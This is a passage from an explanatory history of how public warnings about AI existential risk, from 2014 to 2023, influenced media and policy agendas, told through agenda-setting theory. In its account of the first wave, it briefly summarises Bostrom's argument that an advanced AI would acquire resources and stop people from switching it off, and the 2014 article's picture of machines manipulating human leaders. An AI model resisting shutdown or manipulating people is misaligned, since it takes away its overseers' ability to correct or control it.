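# How elite public warnings shaped the AI risk policy agenda, 2014 to 2026

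## How does a public warning become a policy?

Elite warnings about artificial intelligence are public statements of serious risk by people whose fame, expertise or position gives them reach. Scientists, entrepreneurs, heads of AI companies and laboratory staff have all issued them. Many concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2014 they have come in three main waves:

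- 2014 to 2017: the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others warned that advanced AI could end badly for humanity, and researchers signed open letters on AI safety and autonomous weapons.
- 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and company heads later signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.
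- 2025 to 2026: scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), and executives and staff at AI companies issued warnings of their own.

Some of these warnings came shortly before new laws and public institutions. The timing alone is little evidence that the warnings caused them, because new AI products and incidents appeared in the same years and could have led to the same laws. Since the early 1970s, political scientists and media researchers have studied agenda-setting, the process by which some issues get the attention of the media, the public and policymakers. They mostly studied pollution, crime and oil spills, but their theories give some idea of what to look for with AI.

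### Three agendas

In this section, an "agenda" is a set of issues ranked by how much attention each one gets. The term doesn't imply that anyone is promoting them. The media agenda ranks issues by the amount and prominence of their coverage. The public agenda ranks them by what ordinary people tell pollsters matters most. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials and legislators are actively considering. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) distinguishes the three because different things affect them, and most research has dealt only with the media's influence on the public.

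The influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important is well documented. During the 1968 US presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day. In a study published in 1972, they compared the answers with the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news available to those voters, and found that the two rankings of issues matched closely. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies. The vast majority of their comparisons show a correlation of at least +0.50 between the ranking of issues in the news and the public's ranking afterwards.

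A correlation between two rankings doesn't show which one influenced the other, and both might simply follow events. Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, judged the early evidence mixed and ran experiments instead, showing people newscasts edited to dwell on particular problems. Viewers generally came to rate those problems as more important. Weaver and colleagues describe a real-world case from Texas, where the share of people who named crime as the country's top problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. The trend in public worry correlated with newspaper coverage of crime (+0.70), and slightly more strongly with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person (+0.78).

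So the frame matters as well as the volume of coverage. A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its aspects over others. In 1990 the German tabloid *Bild* ran more and more stories about the former East Germany, nearly all of them cheerful, and its more frequent readers later gave the region's problems less importance. A count of AI stories can therefore be a poor measure of attention to AI risk, since a year of heavy coverage of clever new chatbots may include very little about the risks.

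Research on media influence gives mixed evidence on whether warnings about AI catastrophe should move the public. Weaver and colleagues find that the media's effect is strongest on issues that don't touch most people's lives directly, such as foreign policy, because people have little else to go on. This suggests the warnings could be effective, since human extinction is far from daily experience. But McCombs also finds that coverage sets the public agenda only when people think the subject is relevant to them. People have a high "need for orientation" when they find a topic both relevant and uncertain. In one set of results, the correlation between newspapers' ranking of issues and readers' own was +0.68 among people with a high need and +0.29 among people with a low one. AI risk is very uncertain, but its relevance to someone with a mortgage and a sick parent is less obvious. Relentless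 coverage can't make people see a subject as relevant. American news media covered the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal for months without persuading the public that it was a good basis for judging the president.

Elite warnings enter this process early, at the stage where the media's own agenda takes shape. Researchers have studied this stage much less. In a small example from Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Experts who hold no political office can evidently get AI into the newspapers, though getting it onto a parliament's agenda is a separate task.

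### Concern and salience

Polls about AI risk are easy to misread because they measure two different things. Concern is whether people say an issue worries them when a pollster asks about it. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with others. The standard measure of salience is a question Gallup has asked since the 1930s about the most important problem facing the country. Respondents get no list of answers, so they have to think of the issue themselves and put it ahead of everything else.

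People can be concerned about an issue without giving it much attention. By the mid-1990s, according to an article in the environmental policy magazine Resources, concern for the environment had become universal in the United States, but most Americans had turned their attention to other things. In a January 1996 Roper poll, only 12 percent of people put air and water pollution among the problems that troubled them most, roughly the same as in other polls through the decade.

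Politicians risk little at an election by ignoring a worry that nearly every voter shares but hardly any ranks first. Warnings could therefore persuade most of a country that AI might be catastrophic and still put little electoral pressure on its legislators to act. However, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public attention to AI on Twitter predicted attention to it in the US Congress from 2017 to 2019.

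### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to domestic problems rises and falls in a regular way that has little to do with whether the problems themselves are getting better or worse. He divided the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. Pre-problem. The bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
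2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, or something else, suddenly make the public aware of the problem, and people feel sure that society can deal with it fairly soon.
3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, many of whom benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
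4. Decline. Some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. Usually a newer issue is entering its own period of alarm.
5. Post-problem. The issue lives on in a twilight of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs didn't think every problem went through this. The ones that do generally have three features, and AI risk fits them awkwardly.

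One feature of the problems Downs described is that most people suffer from them much less than a minority does, so nothing in most people's own lives reminds them of the problem. Existential risk is an extreme case, since nobody has yet suffered from an extinction. But poverty and racism, two of Downs's examples, have victims who keep pressing their case after everyone else has lost interest, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe can't organise. By this reasoning, attention to existential risk should fade faster than attention to poverty did, leaving professionals and enthusiasts to keep it alive. Present harms from AI, such as lost jobs or deepfake fraud, look much more like the problems Downs had in mind.

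Another feature is that the arrangements behind the problem bring large benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. This is true of AI, since users like the products, investors expect returns, and governments want the military and economic advantages. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, adds that it is easier to direct public anger when there is a small group to blame, as with fossil fuel companies and climate change. AI has such a group in the handful of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Unusually, the people running those companies have given some of the best-known warnings.

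The remaining feature is that the problem is not, or is no longer, intrinsically exciting. Downs pointed to the big-city riots of the 1960s, which held the public's attention while they were on television every night and lost it soon after. Simonpoli quotes his explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". Extinction is dramatic, but there is no footage of it, and warnings about it become less exciting with repetition. But AI companies keep releasing new models, and each release is news. AI may therefore have this feature for a few months at a time and then lose it, in which case attention would rise and fall repeatedly instead of once.

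### What stays behind after the peak

In Downs's cycle, governments may create institutions, programmes and policies while public attention is high. He thought that these "almost always persist" and often do some good after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty in the 1960s and still operating when he wrote. However, Congress replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. Some of the programmes the office started, including Head Start for young children, still continued for decades in other departments.

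*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) describes what may happen after government sets up an organisation. There may be maintenance (it carries on with the same task), succession (a new organisation takes over a similar problem or clientele) or termination (government abolishes it and puts nothing in its place). Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs's original theory never made clear whether people discover the costs of a solution before or after government acts. The timing matters because agencies that already have budgets, staff and clients don't dissolve when the public loses interest, whereas if people discover the costs first, there may be no agency yet. A year's delay in drafting an AI measure could therefore determine whether an agency exists by the time the public loses interest.

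To test the issue-attention cycle, Peters and Hogwood used the official US government manual to code every founding, replacement and abolition of a federal organisation from March 1933 to July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment it was the 1970s, which had 67 percent of the area's activity. Surges of founding tended to be followed by surges of replacement. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls on the most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, in the following decade in four, and before public concern only in social welfare.

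Peters and Hogwood found that activity in five policy areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That result is weaker than it sounds. One of the five areas is education, where by their own count total activity peaked in the 1970s, at the end of the data. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, isn't among the five and shows no rise. Reorganisation is also an imprecise measure of policy, as Peters and Hogwood admit, since governments can reorganise without changing anything else. And decades are too coarse a unit for AI, where attention can rise and fall within a year.

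They also distinguished attention driven by an outside crisis from attention driven by political priorities. During a crisis such as the Second World War, the issue needn't fade through boredom, because the crisis continues. When political priorities drive attention, a new administration may start a round of founding or a round of cuts. AI risk could follow either pattern, depending on whether capable systems cause visible trouble.

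### Windows, shocks and crowding

Downs explains public attention better than he explains government action. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed action in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the US federal government. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and trade proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream is made up of the national mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics come together, usually because a persistent advocate has been waiting to connect them.

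A warning acts mainly on what Kingdon calls the problem stream, the issues that officials recognize as problems. If it names a danger but no remedy, its effect depends on whether somebody else has a policy proposal ready. The speaker's fame may not add much. A famous physicist's warning is closer to a symbol than to a crisis, and Kingdon found, according to Mowl's summary of his book for an MIT course, that powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforce what officials already believe and seldom put an issue on the agenda by themselves.

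In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used a model called punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy usually doesn't change, but sometimes changes all at once. In quiet times, a small community of officials, experts and companies runs a policy area, protected by a favourable public image of its work. American nuclear power was run this way after the Second World War. When the image worsens and opponents find a new venue (a court, a state government, a different congressional committee), attention attracts more attention, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years. The new rules and institutions then remain stable for another long period.

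A focusing event often sets off the change. This is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that draws attention to a problem. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, add that such events are rare and harmful, and that they can open Kingdon's window by revealing policy failures and mobilising people to fix them. They don't always lead to policy change. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. Birkland finds that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant changed policy less. Its effects were invisible, and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already firmly opposed.

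An elite warning fits awkwardly into this scheme. It can be sudden and very visible, but it does no damage, and those who issue it are asking people to act before an accident happens. Climate scientists were in much the same position for years, until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988 provided an event that people could connect to their warnings.

Finally, problems compete for limited public attention. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) argues that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a finite "carrying capacity", so a problem needs continuing drama to keep its place. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the result: a few "celebrity" problems get most of the attention, a larger number survive because activists and professionals keep working on them, and the majority stay at the margins. People also compete to define what a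 problem is about, and the definition changes in successive waves. "AI" could therefore stay in the news for a decade while its meaning shifted from extinction to jobs to competition with China.

### Where the theories disagree

These accounts overlap a good deal, and a patient reader could fit most of them to most histories. But they disagree on several points where evidence from the history of AI policy might show which account fits better.

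In Downs's account, a warning could start the policy process, since his stage of alarm can begin with dramatic events "or for other reasons". Kingdon would expect a warning to work only when a proposal and the politics were ready. Birkland's evidence suggests that visible damage is more likely to prompt action, and that even a warning signed by very famous people would probably do less than a moderately bad accident.

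Downs and Kingdon also differ about the role of the public. Downs thought that sustained public attention generated the pressure for change, so policy should be weak when the public pays little attention. In Kingdon's scheme, the public mood is one influence among several, and a warning that reaches a few dozen officials at the right moment could matter a great deal without changing public opinion. This is probably their most important disagreement for AI, because the people giving the warnings often have direct access to ministers.

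Downs would expect public attention to fade slowly after the peak, with some institutions remaining. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the surge in attention either to produce new policy arrangements that resist change or, if it was too small to break the old ones, to change very little. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, attention to AI risk depends heavily on what else is happening, and a war or a recession could draw attention away from it.

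### A test in four steps

To compare waves of warning that differed in almost every respect, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Did the warning raise attention? The evidence is the volume and framing of news coverage, and polls that measure salience separately from concern.
2. Did officials take the issue up? Hearings, speeches, draft bills and summit agendas count here, especially where they use the warning's own terms or call its signatories as witnesses.
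3. Did a government adopt a measure? This means policy uptake: a law, a binding rule, a budget or a public institution. Voluntary promises by companies fall short of it.
4. Did the measure last? It has to survive both the fall in attention and a change of government.

A warning can pass a later step without passing an earlier one. If officials adopt a measure that the public never heard of, the first answer is no and the third is yes. The fourth step takes some judgment when there is a succession, because the test is whether the concern that produced the measure still has money, staff or legal force behind it. An office that keeps its staff but loses its original purpose has lasted only in name. The Office of Economic Opportunity shows that an office can also close while its purpose continues elsewhere.

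### Three rival hypotheses

People who have followed AI policy disagree about whether the warnings helped lasting policy, hurt it, or made little difference compared with new products and incidents. Those who think the warnings hurt argue variously that they provoked a backlash, drew attention away from present harms, served the companies that issued them, or convinced governments that AI was powerful enough to race for. The table shows what one would expect to find at each step if each hypothesis were true. Preemption, in the last row, means using federal law or federal power to block or override state laws.

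| Step | Warnings helped | Warnings hurt | Warnings made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Coverage of the risk and its salience rise by more than products and incidents can explain | Attention rises, but much of it is ridicule or fatigue, or comes at the expense of other AI harms | Attention follows product launches and incidents, with a brief bump at most after a warning |
| Official interest | Officials who had ignored the risk take it up and credit the warning | Officials take it up, and opponents organise against it or dismiss it as company lobbying | Officials continue with work already under way and cite the warning in passing |
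| Adoption | Measures address the risk in question and come sooner or stronger than they otherwise would | Measures are weaker, favour established companies or speed up a race | Measures resemble earlier drafts or respond to particular products and incidents |
| Survival | Measures keep their purpose after attention falls and governments change | Opponents repeal measures, or use preemption against them, partly because of their link with the warnings | Survival depends on elections, budgets and industry pressure, whatever anyone warned |

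A burst of headlines and hearings is consistent with both "helped" and "hurt", so deciding between them requires the later rows and evidence about what opponents were reacting to. Different hypotheses may also be right in different places, or a warning may help a measure pass and then help its opponents defeat it.

It is harder to tell whether warnings helped or made little difference. The pause letter of March 2023 appeared four months after the chatbot ChatGPT, so we can't observe the effect of one without the other that spring. The most useful cases are those where warnings and products did not coincide. Between 2014 and 2017, many famous people warned about AI while no chatbot had a mass audience, so those years are the closest available test of warnings alone.

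## What did the warnings of 2014 to 2017 achieve, and what remained by 2022?

The first wave began in May 2014 with a short article in the British newspaper The Independent, which took as its starting point the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They expected autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval after that. Further ahead, they thought machines might keep redesigning themselves until they could manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand.

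The article contains hardly any policy. The four scientists mentioned that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against autonomous weapons, but they themselves complained that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the risks. Tegmark had co-founded one of the institutes they named, the Future of Life Institute, that March.

In the summer, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly surpass human abilities, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. People would therefore have to work out how to control such a system before anyone built it, because they might not get a second chance.

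Better-known people then made the point more briefly. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Reporters were still repeating the phrase the following January, in articles such as TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI*. In October he compared AI to "summoning the demon", according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could "spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he too was concerned about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people weren't. Of all these people, only Russell was a professional AI researcher.

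### The 2015 letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute set out to bring in the researchers. On 2 January 2015 about 70 of them met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks closed to reporters, and about a week later the institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is mild, and the words "extinction" and "superintelligence" don't appear in it. The signatories recommend "expanded research" on making AI robust and beneficial, on the grounds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and they ask governments for nothing. In an attached document with almost the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed examples of such research, including work on self-driving cars and the effect of automation on jobs, and raised the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence near the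 end.

The request was modest enough to attract people who disagreed about most other things. Bostrom signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation. Other signatories included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who issued their own warnings years later. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AI Magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

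Some of the press described the letter inaccurately. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, reported on the technology site CNET that the signatories were pledging to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was close to the opposite of what they had signed, which recommended more research. The BBC's summary of the letter was mostly fair, but the reporter added Hawking's remark from the month before about the end of the human race. The news agency AFP, however, published a calm and accurate story, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

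In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an angry columnist accused journalists of lying about the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it, told him that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about little besides superintelligence. Musk then announced a $10 million gift to the institute and said human civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. The columnist added an update admitting he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

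The reporters had misdescribed the letter, but they were right about the fears of some people behind it. Hawking and Musk gave the letter much of its news value, and reporters framed it around the two men's earlier remarks. Even the research money became a story about robots, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). Such headlines show how hard it was for the institute to make a moderate request through people famous for alarming remarks about AI, though it would take systematic counts to establish what typical coverage was like.

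### Money and institutions

Musk's donation is the best-documented effect of the letter. Kumar (2015) quotes him in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He was already on the institute's scientific advisory board and had been warning about AI for months, so he might have given the money anyway. But the donation came only about two weeks after the conference began.

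Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and 37 won a share of about $7 million, of which about $6 million came from Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) page. Russell and a Berkeley graduate student, Paul Christiano, led projects on how AI systems could learn what people value. Others worked on systems that explain their own decisions, on the economics of automation, and on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Two existing institutes, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, shared a £1 million grant for technical and policy research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

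These were small sums beside the roughly £400 million that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind a year earlier, but Open Philanthropy regarded the programme as the first to explicitly fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped it review the applications. Open Philanthropy worried that work in this field might attract "counterproductive regulation", though it expected its grant to lower that risk on balance. At this stage the funders were trying to build a research field and were not promoting legislation.

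In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The founders set out to build advanced AI themselves, for everyone's benefit, so that Google wouldn't lead the field alone. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei and several colleagues left soon afterwards and founded Anthropic in 2021.

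The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. Some principles concern research culture, and others concern values such as privacy. Under the last few, which address the long term, planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be proportionate to their expected impact, and developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Under another, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. LeCun and Bengio were among the many signatories, but the principles had no means of enforcement. California's legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

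### What the White House made of it

The US government looked into the matter in 2016, when the White House held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments. It received 161, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects many of those about long-term risk. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that had been concerned about superintelligence since before the first wave. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics that it considered ready for funding, including how to ensure that people can always interrupt an AI system. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values.

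The professional societies were much less enthusiastic. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, said that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence and complained that prominent people from outside the field were promoting the idea in the media. He still wanted funding for "AI Safety Engineering". Sven Koenig, writing for another society's AI group, objected to the press's interest in "celebrity non-experts". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs. The speakers' fame had helped bring superintelligence to officials' attention, but it had also given opponents an easy reason to dismiss the subject.

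The government answered in October with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials acknowledged the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, to which "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention, but concluded that such distant worries "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and invest in research on longer-term ones. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years.

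President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with Wired. He said he had talked to people like Musk who worried about superintelligence, and that it would be prudent to watch for signs of more general AI. But he had told his national security team to concentrate on nearer dangers, and he thought later generations would see general AI coming and could deal with it then.

The people who had called for attention to AI risk disagreed about whether they had got it. MIRI's staff called the White House OSTP report "very promising" because officials had taken the topic seriously enough to recommend research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had signed the 2015 letter, mocked the report's comparison between AI and mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew better and were trying not to alarm anyone.

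MIRI's reading is fair, judged by what the signatories had requested. They wanted research, and the government agreed it was a good idea. The argument that policy should be the same either way was also reasonable so long as general AI was decades off. It doesn't hold for measures such as licensing powerful models or halting their development, which make sense mainly if the danger may be close. Hardly anyone of note was proposing such measures in 2016.

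In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and a rare case for regulating before anything had gone wrong. He wanted a public agency that would first study the technology and then write rules, but no such agency followed. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had spent years cutting regulation, was surprised to hear an entrepreneur ask for rules before anyone knew what they were for. Musk said that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, which is roughly what Birkland's work on focusing events would predict. About a week after the meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible".

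### Autonomous weapons

One warning of the period did include a call for a specific law. In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers published a second letter through the Future of Life Institute, with Musk, Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky among the signatories. They urged the United Nations to support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as The Conversation's *Open letter* reported. They accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but argued that this would make going to war easier.

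The UN talks, however, were already under way. Russell himself pointed out that a treaty was in the works, according to WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in November 2012. Government experts first met in Geneva in May 2014, the same month as the article in The Independent. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers.

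After the letter, the talks went on at the pace of arms control:

- 2016: governments agreed to set up a formal group of experts, which first met in November 2017. In between, the heads of more than 100 robotics and AI companies, again including Musk, sent the UN another open letter.
- 2019: the member states adopted eleven guiding principles, none of them binding.
- 2021: a review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.
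- 2023: the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4.

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, with a deadline in 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". Tegmark, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

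The scientists' letter appears to have changed little. It gave the campaign publicity and technical authority, and it may have helped to win over smaller countries. But the talks began before the letter, and although most governments that took a position came to favour a treaty, they could not get one. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners had a problem and a proposal, but for eleven years they lacked favourable politics. Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in the 1990s and went outside the convention to write a treaty with willing countries only. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have so far mostly kept to talks that include Russia and the United States.

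### The quiet years

Warnings from famous people became rarer after 2017. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and Hawking died the following month. Officials talked about AI more than before, but they seldom mentioned extinction.

Much of the discussion was about growth and China. In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, and his budget office later told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper innovation. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete and asked for $32 billion a year in non-military research funding by 2026.

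Bias was the other large subject. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for as many as 35 percent of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by use, with strict requirements for hiring, credit and policing and no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, dealt with discrimination, privacy and faulty automated decisions.

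Bias had an advantage over existential risk as a political issue because researchers could measure it in products already on sale, and a city council could ban one of those products. Advocates of action on existential risk could point to no comparable evidence or victims, and after 2017 they had fewer celebrity supporters. Attention to existential risk declined roughly as Downs's cycle would lead one to expect for a problem of that kind.

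Governments still paid some attention to existential risk, in measures that few voters are likely to have heard of. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal assessments of threats to humanity, including those from emerging technologies.

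### Did the first wave fail?

The warnings of 2014 to 2017 attracted attention but failed to get laws passed. Officials seriously considered the risk for a few months in 2016, then set it aside. By the end of 2022 no government had a binding rule on the most capable AI models, so there was no measure whose survival could be tested. Of the three hypotheses, "made little difference" best fits the legal record of this period. The period doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of warnings, because AI also had some spectacular successes, such as the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a Go champion in March 2016. But those successes should have made the warnings more persuasive, and the warnings still produced no rules.

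Most of the people behind the wave had asked for research, which makes it less fair to call the wave a failure. By 2022 a small profession was working on AI risk. Russell had opened a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016, and researchers at Bostrom's institute had started the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. In Washington, Open Philanthropy put $55 million into a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some of these people had also begun to write the sort of proposals that the first wave had lacked, and these were available when officials wanted ideas in 2023. In 2020 Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors recommended outside audits of AI developers and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A year later Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should build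 their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do.

How much of this came from the famous warnings is uncertain. MIRI and the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge existed before 2014. Open Philanthropy chose AI risk as a priority in March 2015, soon after the letter, but it had been studying the subject already. The field would probably have grown without Hawking and Musk, only later and with less money at the start. Downs expected organisations founded during a peak of attention to outlive it, and these did, although nearly all were private and depended on a few donors. (Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.)

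OpenAI is the strongest evidence that the warnings of 2014 to 2017 had influence. Its founders started the company partly because they feared advanced AI, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which did more than any letter to bring AI to the public's attention. Because ChatGPT was partly a result of the warnings of 2014, it is hard to weigh warnings against products as rival causes of what happened next.

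## How did the warnings of 2023 reach governments?

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written for him. The chatbot was two months old and already had an estimated 100 million users. Hawking and Musk had issued their warnings when there was nothing like it, whereas the people behind the next wave had an audience that was already thinking about AI. Governments also acted much faster this time:

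- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model.
- 29 March: the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March, makes headlines.
- 1 May: The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google.
- 4 May: President Biden and Vice President Harris meet the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 16 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a Senate subcommittee.
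- 24 May: the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes the Statement on AI Risk.
- 21 July: seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 13 September: the Senate holds the first of nine AI forums.
- 30 October: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 and 2 November: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes.

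### What the warnings asked for

The pause letter made the most specific request. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. They complained of an "out-of-control race" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). They also wanted regulators to track the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, and governments to fund safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in training.

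Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. By the institute's own count, it eventually had 31,810 signatories. The first 1,100 included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign. Neither did Bill Gates, who doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

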